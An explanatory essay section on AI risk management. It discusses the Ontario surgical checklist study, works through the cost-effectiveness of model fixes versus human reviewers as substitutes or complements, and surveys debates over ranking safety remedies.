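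*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations at 101 hospitals before the province adopted checklists with 106,370 afterwards. The adjusted death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.03). The complication rate barely changed, from 3.86% to 3.82%.

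The Ontario result rules out a halving of deaths like the one in the first study, but it doesn't show that checklists are useless. If the small drop was real, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months. Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve, because their death rate was already low and about 61% of the operations were outpatient procedures.

It is unclear why the large effect disappeared. The first study had no comparison group, so some of the benefit it found may have had other causes. Or Ontario's teams may have filled in the form without having the conversation it was supposed to start. From July 2010 the province required hospitals to publish how often they used the checklist, and by 2013 nearly all the large community hospitals reported 99% or 100%. Lucian Leape of Harvard doubted such figures, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.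 Poor preparation is a less likely cause, since 97 of the 101 hospitals had run an educational programme or something similar. But Urbach and colleagues note that earlier studies found effects as large as the first study's only when hospitals added team training or made the checklist part of a wider safety system.

AI companies and regulators use many similar documents, including impact assessments, release checklists and the written procedures that the EU AI Act requires. Such a document will probably achieve less once everyone has to complete it than it does in a pilot at a few keen organizations. Completion rates are also a poor measure of success. A regulator would learn more by checking whether a known problem planted in a test case stops a release.

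### Where the next euro does most good

The hierarchy ranks measures by how well they usually work, without accounting for what they cost a particular company or what that company already does. A company should spend each additional euro where it prevents the most further harm, and stop when the next euro would prevent less than a euro's worth of harm. Most measures have diminishing returns. For example, a tenth tester may find very little because the first tester has already found the obvious faults.

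The right split of effort depends on how the remedies affect each other. They are **substitutes** when each could prevent some of the same incidents, so having one makes the other less valuable. For instance, either better software or an attentive operator might have prevented the Uber crash in Tempe.

Suppose a company has 100 AI incidents a year. A model fix would prevent 60% of them, and a second reviewer would halve whatever number is left.

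| What the company does | Prevented by the fix | Prevented by the reviewer | Incidents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fix only | 60 | – | 40 |
| Reviewer only | – | 50 | 50 |
| Model fix, then reviewer | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Reviewer, then model fix | 30 | 50 | 20 |

The reviewer prevents 50 incidents without the fix but only 20 once the fix is in place. The fix also prevents fewer incidents if the reviewer is already there. Whichever remedy the company adds second will therefore look less effective, although 20 incidents remain in either order.

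Costs can change which remedy should come first. Suppose the fix costs €300,000 and the reviewer costs €100,000 a year. Over one year, the reviewer prevents incidents for €2,000 each, and adding the fix prevents 30 more for €10,000 each. If a typical incident does €8,000 of harm, the company should hire the reviewer and leave the model unchanged, even though the fix would prevent more incidents.

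Over three years, however, the company should pay for both the reviewer and the fix. The reviewer's salary comes to €300,000, while the fix still costs €300,000 if it needs no further work. Adding the fix to the reviewer's work prevents another 90 incidents, at about €3,300 each. This is the usual argument for engineering controls, which cost more at first and less later. The argument is weaker for AI when developers replace their models every few months, because a new version can undo an old fix.

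Remedies are **complements** when each makes the other more valuable. Engineers can correct only the faults they know about, so a model fix often depends on someone detecting the problem and reporting it. Suppose again that there are 100 incidents and that the fix removes 60% of those caused by detected faults:

incidents left = 100 × (1 − share detected × 60%)

If a company would otherwise have 100 incidents, and its fixes prevent 60% of those whose faults it detects, then detecting the faults behind half of them prevents 30 incidents. If better reporting raises detection to 90%, the same fixes prevent 54. Better reporting therefore prevents 24 more incidents, but only if someone corrects the faults. It also makes better engineering more worthwhile. Raising the fixes' success rate from 60% to 80% prevents 10 more incidents when detection is 50%, and 18 more when it is 90%.

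A reviewer who corrects an AI's mistakes without reporting them is a substitute for a better model. If she also reports each mistake to the engineers, she helps them improve the model. Reporting may take her only a few minutes a day, so it is often an easy way to get more from both the review and the engineering work.

### Difficulties with the rule

A company rarely knows these percentages before it spends the money. Model fixes are easier to test than organizational changes, so a company that funds only what it can measure will probably spend too little on organizational safety management.

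The rule also requires a common measure of harm. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists economic losses, physical injuries, damage to society and violations of rights among the risks of advanced AI, and notes that it is unclear how to add them up. In established risk management, a company can sometimes accept one risk if it has reduced risk elsewhere by at least as much. That is reasonable when the people who bear the accepted risk also benefit from the reduction, but much harder to defend if a police force accepts more false matches for Black women because it has reduced them for everyone else.

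The company also may not pay for the harm. Austin's school bus fines, for example, were tiny compared with the harm if a car hit a child. A company that counted only its own costs would spend too little on both kinds of remedy. Fines and liability can correct this, but only if their size reflects the harm.

### Who argues for which priority

People who want to apply the hierarchy to AI usually start from engineering standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* uses a three-step version that puts safe design first, then guards, then information for users. Safe design comes first because protection built into a product tends to last, while guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. Feakins and colleagues similarly recommend that developers eliminate hazards where they can, then reduce the remaining risk.

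Others, such as Leveson and Dobbe, put the organization first, because they expect limited benefits from making one component more reliable. Popchanovska and colleagues argue that AI failures usually come from combinations of poor design, weak testing and gaps in governance, rather than isolated technical defects. They base this partly on thousands of news articles about incidents, which are weak evidence of what caused a failure because they reflect what reporters and companies said about it.

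The main disagreement is whether a developer can build safety into a model as reliably as an engineer can build it into a machine. For a narrow system with a known fault, such as MCAS, engineers largely can. For a general-purpose model, current methods mostly change how often it misbehaves. This weakens the case for starting with the design, but not the case for removing permissions and setting hard limits, which do not depend on the model's behaviour.

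A third group would rather combine remedies than rank them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), current techniques all have flaws, but layering them can give much stronger protection. Layering makes sense when nobody knows which layer will fail, but it leaves open how much a company should spend on each one. Money spent on a weak layer could have done more good elsewhere.

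The available remedies also depend on who is choosing. A hospital can't retrain a vendor's model, but it can switch the model off, which is a stronger control than retraining. A developer can change the model but can't train every customer's staff.

### What companies spend

There is little data on how much AI developers and users spend on each kind of remedy. Figures such as the computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring, or the number of engineers Anthropic moved to security, don't show how either company divides its safety budget between correcting models and managing people.

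Popchanovska and colleagues come closest to a broad picture of what organizations do after incidents. They used a language model to find responses in 6,893 news articles and sort them into 32 types, producing 23,994 labels. They started from a list of expert-recommended measures that *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) had organized into categories such as risk management and model alignment. About 40% of the labels didn't fit that list, so the researchers added types such as restricting a feature, going to court, paying compensation, retraining staff and denying responsibility.

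This suggests that what organizations do after a failure is quite different from what experts advise them to do in advance. It doesn't show how organizations divide their spending, because a lawsuit and a one-line correction each count once. The articles also overrepresent responses that outsiders can see, such as withdrawing a chatbot, and probably miss less visible ones, such as spending a year improving tests.

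Better records would have to decide how to classify work that serves both purposes. When an employee reports a fault and an engineer spends a week tracing it, the company could reasonably record that week as either engineering or safety management.
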